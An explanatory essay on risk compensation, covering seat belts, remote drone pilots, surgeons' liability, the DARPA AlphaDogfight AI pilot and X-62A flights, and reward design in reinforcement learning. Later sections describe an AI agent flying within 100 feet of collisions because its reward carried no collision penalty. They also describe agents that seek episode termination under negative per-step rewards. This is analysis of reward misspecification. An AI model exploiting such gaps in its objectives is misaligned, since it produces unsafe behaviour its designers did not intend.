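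Seat belts seem to produce much less risk compensation. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used data on belt use in every US state from 1983 to 1997. States passed their belt laws at different times, so Cohen and Einav could compare changes in states that had just passed one with changes elsewhere. A law raised belt use by about 11 percentage points if police could enforce it only after stopping a driver for something else, and by about 22 points if they could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt.

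Deaths inside cars fell as more people wore seat belts, but by less than the government had assumed. The shortfall could be a sign that belts made drivers careless. If so, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died, but Cohen and Einav found no significant increase in those deaths. A simpler explanation for some of the shortfall may be that the last people to start wearing belts differ from those who wore them all along.

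One reason for the difference between belts and brakes is that drivers notice improved brakes every time they slow down, whereas a belt makes a difference only in a crash, which most drivers rarely have. James Hedlund's review *Risky Business* (2000) concludes that people compensate most for a safety measure when they notice it, when it affects them, and when they have a motive and the freedom to change what they do. Streff and Geller (1988) found a similar pattern with go-karts. People who wore a belt from the start drove no faster than people without one. But people who put on a belt after first driving without one sped up relative to those who had worn one throughout. They seem to have reacted to the change in protection rather than to the protection itself.

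On balance, drivers lose part of the benefit of most safety equipment by driving less carefully. The loss is close to zero for seat belts, but it may be the whole benefit for antilock brakes in fatal crashes. The pace model would predict far larger losses. Suppose a belt halves the driver's own stake from 900 to 450 while the weight on harm to others stays at 100. The best pace rises from 0.5 to 0.91, and the chance of an accident from 2.5% to 8.3%. Despite the belt, the driver's expected injury rises from 22.5 to about 37, and pedestrians would die more than three times as often.

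The numbers in the model are invented, and nothing like its result occurred when Americans started wearing seat belts. Drivers follow the habits they have learned rather than recalculating their speed each time their own danger changes. Traffic, police and complaining passengers also restrain them. These restraints don't depend on how badly a crash would hurt the driver, so they still work when the driver is better protected.

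### Pilots who cannot die in the crash

Flying an aircraft remotely removes the pilot's danger completely, whereas a seat belt only reduces the driver's. The pilot sits at a control station and sends commands by radio, sometimes by satellite from another continent. Most of the evidence comes from the MQ-1 Predator and its larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper, two armed aircraft that the US Air Force has flown for many hours.

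Robert Joslin, who teaches aeronautics at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, thinks that the loss of shared fate makes these pilots take more risks. He is concerned for passengers because, as he explains in *Remote control* (2021), airlines may one day fly with one pilot on board and a second on the ground who takes over in an emergency, and people on the ground may fly air taxis. The passengers' lives would then depend on how much risk someone who was completely safe would accept for them.

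Joslin cites transcripts from crashes of US military drones as evidence. In one, the crew say they are in cloud and unsure what the aircraft is doing, and then report a crash. In another, someone says, "I think it just fell out of the sky." He thinks these remarks show a detached attitude, which he says has led to unnecessary, high-risk manoeuvres.

The remarks are weak evidence for that. The crews made them when they had already lost control or were losing it, so they show little about how carefully anyone flew beforehand. Pilots also train to stay calm in emergencies, and they can joke while handling the aircraft carefully. The first crew didn't know what its aircraft was doing, which suggests a lack of information as much as a lack of concern. It would be better to compare decisions that remote pilots made while they still had a safe choice with what pilots on board did in the same situation.

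The loss of a Predator near Kandahar, Afghanistan, on 29 March 2013 is a closer case, because its crew did have such a choice. Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018), in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates*, reconstruct the flight from the Air Force's investigation. A weather technician warned the crew, who were in Fargo, North Dakota, of an approaching front and recommended leaving the area by 10:00. At 09:45, a base that expected an imminent attack asked for support, and the crew and the technician agreed to stay for up to 30 minutes longer. Lightning struck the ground within 10 nautical miles at 09:56. The crew began to leave at 10:28, the aircraft entered cloud at 10:35, and its link to the crew failed four minutes later. Investigators concluded that lightning had damaged the aircraft's electrical circuits.

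Jaussi and Hoffmann suggest that the crew may have stayed because the weather could not hurt them. That is plausible, but the crew also had a good reason to stay, because soldiers at the base were expecting an attack. The storm endangered only the aircraft, and the crew may have accepted that risk for the soldiers' safety. A pilot on board who made the same decision would also have been risking their own life. The Air Force's investigators found no evidence that human factors contributed to the loss.

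Caring less about the aircraft can even be safer. Hobbs, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, a chapter written at NASA's Ames Research Center, points out that a pilot on board tries to save the aircraft and the people in it. When nobody is on board, only people on the ground and in other aircraft are in danger, so the best decision may be to crash on purpose in an empty place. A pilot who doesn't fear the impact has no selfish reason to aim for a road or a playing field instead. Before NASA used a remotely piloted aircraft to monitor wildfires in 2007, planners identified more than 280 places where it could come down if the engine failed.

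### Giving remote pilots the feel of flight

If remote pilots fly aggressively because they are in no danger, imitating the danger might make them fly more gently. Engineers can try this with a motion platform, a cockpit on moving supports that tilts and jolts the pilot as the distant aircraft turns. Joslin writes that numerous studies have found that pilots manoeuvre less aggressively when they feel such motion, but he names none of the studies, which makes the claim hard to assess.

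An early project of this type took place at Drexel University in Philadelphia. Hing and Oh (2008), in *Development of an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Piloting System*, connected a four-axis motion platform to a commercial flight simulator and to the hardware for flying a real drone. They modelled the Mako, a 130-pound military drone. The platform received the aircraft's rates of rotation and briefly moved the pilot in the same direction. Among other things, they asked whether a sensation of sharing the aircraft's fate would change how pilots made decisions and took risks.

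The paper presents shared fate as a hypothesis that came out of discussions with cognitive psychologists. It also mentions accident investigators who had noticed drone pilots making needlessly risky manoeuvres. It sets out a plan for three groups of participants: Predator pilots who have also flown aircraft from on board, Predator pilots who haven't, and pilots who fly drones by watching them from the ground. It gives no group sizes and leaves assessing how well the system works to a second stage of the project, so it can't support a claim about how remote pilots in general respond to motion.

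Later writers have nevertheless repeated the idea with more confidence. *Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2026), a review of research on drone pilots, attributes to Wheatcroft and colleagues the statement that pilots without shared fate may fly more aggressively and so have more accidents. But the experiment by Wheatcroft and colleagues that the review describes compared people with different experience and did not test the effect of having more or less to lose. Professional pilots, private pilots, video gamers and a control group made decisions at different levels of danger, and the professionals and the gamers were the most confident.

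Even a large, careful experiment with a motion platform would be hard to interpret. Hing and Oh note that pilots on board fly partly by feel and ease off the controls when the forces become too strong. The platform gives a remote pilot some of that information back, so the pilot may fly more smoothly because they can tell how hard they are turning, rather than because they are afraid. The platform also restores the sensation of danger without putting the pilot at risk of death.

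A better experiment would separately vary the information pilots get and what they stand to lose. One group could see on a screen the same forces that another group feels through the seat. Within each group, some pilots could lose a substantial bonus if they crashed. If pilots with the same information flew more gently when a bonus was at risk, that would be evidence that having something to lose affects caution. Flight simulators also remove physical danger, as one did for the human pilot who fought an AI in a 2020 contest.

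### The accident record of remotely piloted aircraft

Some remotely piloted aircraft have had much higher accident rates than crewed aircraft, which at first looks like strong evidence for shared fate. According to Hobbs, some in the early 2000s had 30 to 300 times as many accidents per flight hour as private and other general aviation. The US Army reported 49.3 accidents per 100,000 hours for its remotely piloted aircraft and 4.4 for its crewed ones, and it thought the true rate for the remotely piloted aircraft was even higher because crews failed to report many accidents. US Customs and Border Protection's MQ-9 drones had 53 accidents per 100,000 hours between 2006 and 2010, though they had flown relatively few hours.

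Comparing only destroyed aircraft is more reliable, because they are easy to define and hard to leave out of the records. In 2015, the US Air Force lost 4.0 MQ-9s in accidents per 100,000 flight hours, almost ten times the rate of 0.41 for its crewed aircraft.

But the crewed aircraft in that comparison had been in service much longer. Accident rates usually fall as an air force gains experience with a new type and repairs its faults. Jaussi and Hoffmann therefore compared the MQ-9 with six crewed aircraft after each type had flown the same total number of hours. They counted Class A mishaps, which at the time meant accidents that destroyed an aircraft, killed or permanently disabled someone, or cost at least $2 million. Each number in the table is the average rate per 100,000 hours from the aircraft's introduction up to that point.

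| Aircraft | First 100,000 hours | First 225,000 hours | First 506,250 hours | First 1,139,063 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 (remotely piloted) | 11.5 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| F-16 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 10.0 | 6.8 |
| F-15 | 10.6 | 8.8 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| A-10 | 12.6 | 9.3 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| U-2 | 13.3 | 7.7 | 6.1 | not reached |
| B-1 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.3 | not reached |
| F-22 | 6.4 | 5.8 | not reached | not reached |

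By this comparison, the MQ-9 has an ordinary record for a new military aircraft. It did better than the F-16 throughout and ended slightly below the F-15 and A-10. Jaussi and Hoffmann also ran statistical tests and found a significant difference only for the F-16. These tests add little to the rates because they treat overlapping averages as separate observations, and Jaussi and Hoffmann themselves offer them as a description, not as a basis for statistical conclusions.

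The comparison may favour the MQ-9 for other reasons. The F-16, F-15 and A-10 passed a million hours in the 1980s, when engines and electronics were less reliable. Fighters practise violent manoeuvres close to each other, whereas an MQ-9 spends much of its time circling. A cheaper aircraft is also less likely to suffer $2 million of damage without being destroyed. The F-22, which is closest to the MQ-9 in age, started with a lower rate, but the gap was small by 225,000 hours.

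The fall in the MQ-9's own mishap rate is harder to explain away. Over its first 100,000 hours, the rate was 11.5 Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours. From the rounded figures, the aircraft had roughly 21 in its first 506,250 hours and 19 in the next 632,813, so the later rate was about 3 per 100,000, below the overall average of 3.5. Its pilots were on the ground the whole time and had no physical danger to fear, so something else must have caused most of the early accidents, or at least made them possible.

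Ken Pascoe, a systems safety engineer at the Air Force Safety Center, attributed the improved safety of remotely piloted aircraft to design and re-engineering, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Pilots' lack of physical risk could still account for some of the remaining accidents, and it may have made early faults more dangerous if pilots took chances with unreliable equipment. But because engineering changes produced much of the improvement, the early accident rates cannot measure what happens when pilots stop fearing for their lives.

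### Other reasons why these aircraft crash

Hobbs attributes part of the high accident rate to the aircraft. Many used components that no aviation authority had certified, and they often lacked backup systems. Mechanical failures still destroy Reapers. Air Force accident reports since 2021 cover 12 that were lost outside combat, and Task & Purpose reports that investigators blamed mechanical failures for some and pilots' mistakes for others. One lost its propeller over the Mediterranean, a failure that a pilot could not have repaired in flight, even with their own life at risk. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* (2025) describes a worn ring, of a type with a history of failure, that was due for replacement after about 1,500 hours.

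Remote control also adds a delay between the pilot's command and the pilot seeing the aircraft respond. A command sent through a nearby antenna takes about a tenth of a second to reach the aircraft, and the picture of its response takes time to come back. By satellite, the round trip can take a second or more. Even delays of less than a tenth of a second make it harder to follow a moving target, so a pilot who steers continuously by satellite will tend to correct too late and too much. Nearly all such aircraft therefore have some automatic control, and the pilot mostly supervises it.

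The pilot also can't hear the engine change, smell smoke or feel the aircraft tilt. Hobbs mentions a pilot who apparently didn't know the aircraft was upside down shortly before it crashed. Another noticed a stuck throttle only when the aircraft had climbed 300 feet past the altitude where it should have levelled off. In a cockpit, the pilot would have felt it still climbing.

Poorly designed controls add to the risk. One pilot switched off the engine while trying to lower the landing gear, because the two buttons were next to each other. On NASA's Ikhana, a remotely piloted research aircraft, the pilot needed seven steps through computer menus to make the aircraft stand out on an air traffic controller's radar, compared with one step in an ordinary cockpit. Hobbs, in *Human Factors of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, describes an operator who put a manual down on a keyboard and accidentally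 armed the command that ends the flight. The operator saw the countdown in time to cancel it.

That last incident comes from a study in which 23 remote pilots recalled 90 hazardous events and errors. They described lost radio links, confusing displays, unexpected behaviour by the automation, and mistakes made when control of the aircraft passed from one station to another. None of the categories concerns pilots who didn't care enough, but pilots may not recognise that attitude in themselves, and few would volunteer it to a researcher.

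A Reaper crash in Nevada on 7 June 2016 shows how several of these problems can combine. As Jaussi and Hoffmann recount, a new crew had just taken over the aircraft at 8,500 feet without realising that the autopilot had a minimum altitude of 9,000. When the aircraft began to climb, the pilot thought it was malfunctioning and, to take control quickly, used a command that also turned off the automatic protection against stalling, which is a loss of lift when the nose points too high for the aircraft's speed. The pilot then went back to the handover checklist, missed the warnings and didn't carry out the recovery procedure. The pilot had only displays and alarms to rely on, whereas a pilot on board learns to recognise an approaching stall partly by sound and feel.

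Investigators often sort human errors with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which separates slips in carrying out a skilled action from bad decisions and errors of perception. If a lack of danger were the main problem, we would expect bad decisions to make up an unusually large share of remote pilots' errors. Jaussi and Hoffmann found that slips were the most common, followed by bad decisions and then errors of perception, both in studies of crewed aircraft and in studies of the Predator and Reaper drones.

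Human error also accounts for no larger a share of drone accidents than of accidents in crewed aircraft. It contributed to 42% of 52 serious Predator and Reaper accidents between 2004 and 2012, while pilots caused 75% of American non-commercial general aviation accidents in 2014. But a smaller share of a much higher accident rate may still mean more errors per hour, and unreliable machines reduce the pilot's share without making the pilot more careful. Joslin adds that investigators who use HFACS could miss the influence of shared fate, because HFACS doesn't directly include it.

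Hobbs lists several unanswered questions in the field, including how remote pilots' decisions are affected by not sharing the aircraft's fate. Later evidence hasn't settled this question. There is good evidence that remote pilots crash because they lack information, time and reliable equipment, but very little that lack of fear causes crashes.

Pilots who fly from the ground still have other things to lose. A pilot who destroys an aircraft worth millions of dollars faces an investigation and perhaps the end of a career. In the pace model, these losses are part of the pilot's own stake, which falls when the pilot leaves the cockpit but doesn't reach zero. What remains could be large enough to keep most of these pilots careful.

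### Surgeons and the threat of a lawsuit

Surgeons have always worked under these conditions, since a mistake in an operation injures only the patient, apart from a small risk of infection to the surgeon. Many surgeons are careful because they care about their patients, but they also have a personal stake, because a patient can sue them and a bad result can damage their reputation. The law makes this stake larger for some doctors than for others, which lets researchers observe its effect.

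Doctors say that the risk of being sued affects how they practise. David Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, including surgery, when malpractice insurance was expensive and hard to find (*Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment*, 2005). They found that 93% reported practising defensive medicine, which means choosing treatment partly to avoid lawsuits. Many ordered scans and tests that the patient didn't need. In the previous three years, 42% had restricted their practice, for instance by giving up operations that often lead to complications or avoiding patients with complex problems.

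Doctors who want lower insurance premiums have a reason to exaggerate in such a survey, so records of what they did are better evidence. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan, 1996) examined the treatment of elderly Americans with serious heart disease. Some states had passed laws that directly reduced doctors' liability, for example by limiting the damages a court could award. In those states, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5% to 9% relative to other states. The laws had no substantial effect on deaths or complications, so the extra treatment had apparently protected doctors more than patients.

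Military hospitals allow an even closer comparison. When Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied them, American service members could not sue over negligent treatment in a military hospital, but family members treated there could. In *Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity* (2019), Frakes and Gruber estimate that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, and they found no measurable harm to patients. Doctors who could not be sued treated their patients with much the same care, so liability accounted for only a small part of that care.

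Taking liability away may still do harm that appears slowly. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black's *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022) measured preventable problems in hospitals, such as infections and objects left inside patients after surgery, in five states that limited damages between 2003 and 2005. Safety gradually worsened in these states compared with others. Some of the caution that liability produces is therefore useful, but a study that follows patients only briefly, or counts only deaths and major complications, could miss the benefit.

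Part of the trouble is that liability is only weakly linked to harm. Harvard researchers matched New York hospital records with lawsuits and found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence had made a claim. When a patient does win, insurance pays most of the money. For a company, such as one that runs driverless taxis, liability is mainly a financial cost. An insured surgeon still risks years of legal proceedings and public blame, and can reduce that risk by ordering a scan, whether or not it helps the patient.

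Reputation can have similar effects. From around 1990, New York published the death rates of heart bypass patients, adjusted for how ill they had been. The adjusted rate fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992, which supporters took as proof that publication made surgeons and hospitals improve. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove and colleagues compared New York and Pennsylvania, which also published results, with states that didn't. They found that after publication, surgeons in the two states operated on healthier patients, and the sickest heart patients did worse. Because the adjustment for illness was imperfect, a cautious surgeon could still protect a good record by turning away someone likely to die, leaving that patient to face the disease without the operation.

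## An AI fighter pilot with no life to lose

In August 2020, an AI agent won all five simulated dogfights against an experienced US Air Force pilot. It attacked head-on and passed so close to the other aircraft that some observers attributed its success to having no life to lose, although the pilot wasn't in danger either, because he was sitting in a chair wearing a virtual-reality headset.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

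The fights ended a contest called the AlphaDogfight Trials, run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. DARPA wanted to know whether AI agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres, and eight teams built agents to fly a simulated F-16. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulator, which ran much faster than real time so that an agent could learn by trial and error over a huge number of fights. The agent from Heron Systems, a small company, trained for about five weeks against 102 other agents, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*.

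The simulated aircraft had no real gun. An agent did damage by keeping its nose pointed at the opponent, to within about one degree, from between 500 and 3,000 feet away. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat*, describe the scoring and their own entry for Lockheed Martin, a large defence contractor. Each aircraft started with a health of 1. At a distance of *r* feet, an aircraft in the line of fire lost health at a rate of

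(3,000 − *r*)/2,500 per second.

At a range of 2,000 feet, the target lost 0.4 health per second of accurate aim, and at 500 feet, one second of accurate aim destroyed it. Within 500 feet, the gun did nothing. A fight ended when an aircraft ran out of health, when one flew below an altitude of 1,000 feet, which counted as hitting the ground, or after 300 seconds.

Heron's agent won the tournament and then faced the pilot, whom DARPA identified only by his call sign, Banger. He had flown the F-16 for more than 2,000 hours and graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. He never got a shot at Heron's agent. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the official in charge, Colonel Dan Javorsek, praised the agent's skill "in this limited environment".

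One of those limits helped the agent a great deal. The simulator gave it the exact position and movement of both aircraft, which it could use to correct its aim about ten times a second. DeMay and colleagues designed the headset display to give a human pilot similar information, but a human has to read the display and then move the controls. On the other hand, Banger didn't have to endure the g-forces of hard turns, as he would have in a real F-16.

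Heron's agent usually turned straight towards its opponent, fired, and swerved away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation, reports that the agent sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. In real training fights, American pilots must stay at least 500 feet apart. They also can't fire from more than 135 degrees off the opponent's tail, which rules out head-on shots.

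### The self-preservation explanation

The Center for Public Integrity attributed these tactics to an AI system's lack of self-preservation instincts. The agent had no such instincts, but that doesn't explain why it flew so close to other aircraft yet stayed away from the ground.

Heron's agent had to learn to stay away from the ground. In an earlier round, Heron's agents flew below the minimum altitude in almost half of the fights in which they were on the defensive. Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, told Aviation Week that the company then worked on eliminating these crashes before the final. In his last fight, Banger took the agent down towards the minimum altitude, apparently hoping that it would crash, but it didn't. Training had made the agent careful about the ground without making it any more afraid of dying.

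A later dogfight between two small drones in China went much the same way. An AI agent flew one drone and a person on the ground flew the other. Flying's *AI-Powered Pilot Dominates Human Rival in Aerial Dogfight* reports that the person dived, hoping the agent would follow and crash, but the agent waited for the other drone to pull up. The article lists the AI's lack of fear of being harmed among its advantages. But the human pilot couldn't be harmed either, so a difference in physical danger can't explain the result.

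The simulation in the American contest also left out the training rules that the agent supposedly broke because it had no fear. Javorsek told Aviation Week that both aircraft were "violating routinely" the limits on distance and firing angle. If so, Banger, the human pilot, also broke the 500-foot rule while sitting safely in a chair. This is weaker evidence about his attitude than it seems, because two aircraft within 500 feet of each other are both too close, even if one pilot is trying to get away. Banger also believed he was more careful than the agent. He said that years of following the rules had left him uncomfortable with head-on shots and with positions where he might hit something, and that the agent took advantage of this.

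Banger's account suggests that some of a pilot's caution is habit, which persists when the danger is gone. The agent had never flown under the 500-foot rule, so it had no such habit. A human who had learned to fly only in this simulator might have flown much as the agent did.

### What a collision cost the agent

An agent's reward function shows more directly which dangers it had a reason to avoid. Pope and colleagues describe the one they used for Lockheed Martin's agent, which came second. The agent had three policies, or ways of flying, and a fourth program that switched between them ten times a second. One policy was trained to get behind the opponent and stay there. The other two were mainly for shooting, one aggressively and the other more conservatively. The table shows which dangers carried a penalty in training.

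| Danger | Pursuit policy | Aggressive shooter | Conservative shooter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the opponent's line of fire | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty |
| Flying too low | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty |
| Getting too close from behind | Penalty | None | None |
| Getting too close head-on | None | None | None |

The agent therefore had an artificial stake in not being shot and not hitting the ground. The only penalty for getting too close was meant to stop the agent from overshooting an opponent it was chasing. The program that chose between the policies had no penalty for closeness. Pope and colleagues don't list a collision among the events that ended a fight. Nothing in this scheme gave the agent a reason to avoid hitting an aircraft head-on.

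The scoring also gave the agent a reason to keep flying toward its opponent. Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other at about 425 miles per hour each, closing at 1,250 feet per second. An agent that aims perfectly from 3,000 feet down to 500 feet does exactly enough damage to destroy the other aircraft. If it breaks off at 800 feet, it does only 77% of that damage, and the opponent survives.

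At 500 feet, the aircraft are 0.4 seconds from a collision. Even a turn at 9 g, about the limit for an F-16, would move an aircraft only about 23 feet sideways in that time. An agent that keeps shooting for as long as its gun works will come very close to hitting the opponent, because it would do less damage by turning away earlier and would lose nothing in a collision. It has no reason to seek out near misses, since it gains nothing by getting closer than 500 feet.

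An agent that treats a collision this way is indifferent to it, not reckless. Lockheed Martin's agent received its distance from the opponent as an input, but nothing in its training marked a small distance as dangerous in a head-on pass. Bell said that Heron used several different reward functions, so Heron's agent may have been trained differently on this point. But it fought under the same contest rules, and it behaved as one would expect if a collision carried no penalty.

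An agent can look fearless in this way whenever designers leave a danger out of its simulation. Its behavior is sensible in the simulation, but people watching judge it as if the danger were real. DeMay and colleagues point out a related problem: rewards designed to encourage good flying often encourage unintended behavior too. Some later designers have dealt with collisions explicitly. In *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024), a simulated drone earns its final reward only if its missile brings down the opponent, not for ramming it.

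AI pilots with no life to lose can still differ in how close they fly to an opponent. In the tournament final, Lockheed Martin's agent tended to stop attacking inside 800 feet and move to a better position for the next exchange, while Heron's agent kept attacking head-on. Pope and colleagues suspect that Lockheed Martin's agent did this because they had given the aircraft ten times the normal health during training. Fights then lasted longer, so gaining a good position for later was worth more than doing a little extra damage immediately. If they are right, the change made their agent keep more distance without giving it any fear of a collision.

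It also contributed to their agent's loss in the final, because under the real rules the agent usually didn't survive the first exchange. But their agent also beat Banger 5–0, partly with head-on shots of its own, so an agent could beat him without pressing its attacks quite as close as Heron's did.

Heron's agent took large risks with its own simulated life. It often won with little health left, since a narrow win counted as much as an easy one. Against other agents, it scored 213 kills and died 16 times, so it lost about 7% of those fights. That is an excellent tournament record, but a real pilot facing the same odds would have only about an even chance of surviving ten fights. The agent could accept those odds without any preference for risk, because a loss ended only one fight and the simulator then gave it a new aircraft.

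### From the simulator to the X-62A

DARPA next put AI agents into a real aircraft. The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 modified so that experimental software could fly it. In December 2022, four groups tested agents on it against simulated opponents at Edwards Air Force Base in California, with a safety pilot on board to take over if anything went wrong. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations.

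Hefron later said that the simulations' rules also didn't cover how to avoid breaking the aircraft by overloading its structure, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports. The team added structural limits before the live flights. As with collisions, an agent trained without such limits has no reason to avoid overloading the aircraft. If the aircraft is real, overloading it could kill the people on board.

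The team also had to make the agents follow the rules for training fights, which the 2020 agent had never learned. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that engineers wrote safety algorithms for the AI pilot and sometimes changed the flight software within a day. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The team moved a manoeuvre to the real aircraft only once the agents could routinely perform it safely in simulation.

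In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The AI agents began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to attacks and nose-to-nose passes. Lieutenant Colonel Maryann Karlen of the Air Force Test Pilot School said in a video quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were a little over a second apart. The distance was still four times the minimum in the training rules and at least twenty times that of the closest simulated passes.

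DARPA said that the AI broke none of the training rules during the campaign, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. The two pilots on board the X-62A never had to take over from it. This is encouraging, but DARPA ran the tests itself, and the flights built up gradually under close supervision. A couple of dozen flights are also too few to rule out a rare failure. Colonel James Valpiani, who then commanded the Test Pilot School, told reporters that F-16 and F/A-18 pilots had been in dozens of midair collisions over the previous few decades. Those pilots had good reason to fear a collision, but that didn't always prevent one.

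It's also hard for outsiders to tell how much of the rule-following came from the agents' training and how much from other software that limited them. The X-62A's safety trip system, for example, takes an experimental program off the controls if the aircraft passes a set limit. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said this design let the team revise an agent and fly it again within hours. With a system like this, an agent that gave no weight to a collision could still have a good safety record.

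Engineers have since tested software that corrects a pilot's commands before the aircraft reaches a limit. The software keeps calculating whether a backup manoeuvre could still keep the aircraft safe, and blends that manoeuvre into the pilot's commands as the margin shrinks. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes similar software that corrected an AI controller's commands on a simulated X-62A to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a permitted area.

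*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports tests of such software on the real aircraft in September 2024. The software kept the aircraft safe in all 14 tests, including some in which the human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. It didn't depend on the pilot wanting to be careful, so it should also work for an agent without that motive, provided somebody has foreseen the danger and set a limit for it.

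Copp (2024) reports in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that Frank Kendall, the Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A on 2 May 2024 while an AI agent pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour. Kendall's presence didn't give the agent a life to lose, but he and the safety pilots could have been killed in a crash. Because the safety pilots could take control, human fear remained part of the system.

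### Flights in 2026

The flights against a crewed F-16 left out much of what makes real combat dangerous. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the X-62A had not yet used real sensors or faced uncooperative opponents. An agent can much more easily avoid an opponent who has agreed to a test plan than one trying to surprise it, and it can keep its distance more easily when it receives exact positions than when it has to estimate them.

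The Air Force addressed the first of these gaps in April 2026. An AI agent on the X-62A used an infrared sensor to find and intercept a real T-38 jet. It made 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). In a separate programme that month, the Test Pilot School tested what it called enhanced safety rules, which stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its users. The school describes both programmes in a statement published in EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

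AI agents no longer fly only the X-62A. On 16 July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying an ordinary F-16 fitted with a new control kit at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent and can switch it off. The Air Force has converted several F-16s in this way, and DARPA plans to use them to test groups of agents in combat beyond visual range. Valpiani, who ran that programme until July, said that "many hard questions remain" about how far people can trust AI in combat.

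### When a collision is worth risking

In real combat, an uncrewed aircraft may have good reason to take risks that a crewed one should avoid. After losing to Heron's agent, Banger told Aviation Week that he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take head-on shots at an enemy. Peter Singer, who studies the future of war at the think tank New America, suggested to the Center for Public Integrity that such aircraft could also draw enemy fire away from human pilots.

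Suppose a head-on attack increases the chance of shooting down an enemy by 20 percentage points but has a 5% risk of a collision. If a commander values shooting down the enemy at 100, an aircraft at 50 and a friendly pilot's life at 1,000, the attack has an expected benefit of 20. The expected loss is only 2.5 for an empty aircraft, so the attack is worthwhile, but it is 52.5 for a crewed aircraft, so the pilot should refuse. In a training fight between an empty aircraft and a crewed one, a collision would destroy both aircraft and kill the pilot. The expected loss is then 55, and there is no enemy to shoot down.

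An agent that follows these calculations would fly very differently in combat and in training, without being reckless in either. An agent that gives collisions no weight would attack head-on in all three cases, so a good decision in the first case is not evidence that an agent is cautious. Keeping a distance is useful even when no pilot is aboard, because debris from an enemy that explodes at close range can destroy the aircraft's engine.

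Retraining Heron's agent with a single change, so that a collision destroys both aircraft, could show whether it made its close passes in 2020 because collisions carried no penalty. If it still flew within 100 feet of its opponents, the attack would be worth the risk even when collisions count. If it turned away sooner, the missing penalty would explain at least part of its boldness. The X-62A flights can't replace this experiment, because the agents, the aircraft and the rules all changed at once. DARPA has also kept the results of the 2023 dogfights secret, so nobody outside the programme can tell whether following the rules made the agents win less often.

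## Learning agents given an artificial fear

An agent has no reason to avoid collisions unless its training discourages them. Some researchers have tried giving learning agents a signal that works like fear and steers them away from accidents before they happen. Most of these agents are much simpler than an AI fighter pilot, so the signal's effect is easier to see.

### What death costs a learning agent

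Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to maximise its reward. At each step, the agent observes its situation, called the state, chooses an action and receives a reward. An episode, which is one run through a task, can end because the agent finishes the task, runs out of time or makes a fatal mistake, such as driving into a wall. The agent collects no more reward after the episode ends, and in basic reinforcement learning, death has no other consequence.

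Most agents count a later reward for less than an immediate one. With a discount factor of 0.99, each step of delay takes 1% off a reward's value. An agent that earns 1 per step and can carry on indefinitely therefore values its future at

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

This is the agent's own stake, *S* in the pace model. Suppose a shortcut gives a one-time bonus but has a 2% chance of ending the episode. The expected loss is 2% of 100, or 2, so the agent takes the shortcut if the bonus is 3 but not if it is 1.

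How much the agent stands to lose depends on settings that designers may choose for other reasons, such as faster learning. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's future is worth only 10 and the expected loss from the shortcut is 0.2, but with a factor of 0.999 the expected loss is 20. If there is a time limit, an agent that can tell how many steps remain also has less to lose near the end.

Designers sometimes give an agent a negative reward for every step to make it hurry, which can make it seek death instead of avoiding it. At a reward of −1 per step, the agent's future is worth −100 if the episode never ends. Dying ends the episode and raises that value to 0, a gain of 100, so the agent will take the shortcut even without a bonus. Adding the same amount to every reward changes no decisions in a task that never ends, because it changes the value of every option equally, but it can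 change decisions in a task that can end early. Designers can prevent this with a large enough reward for finishing the task or a large enough penalty for dying.

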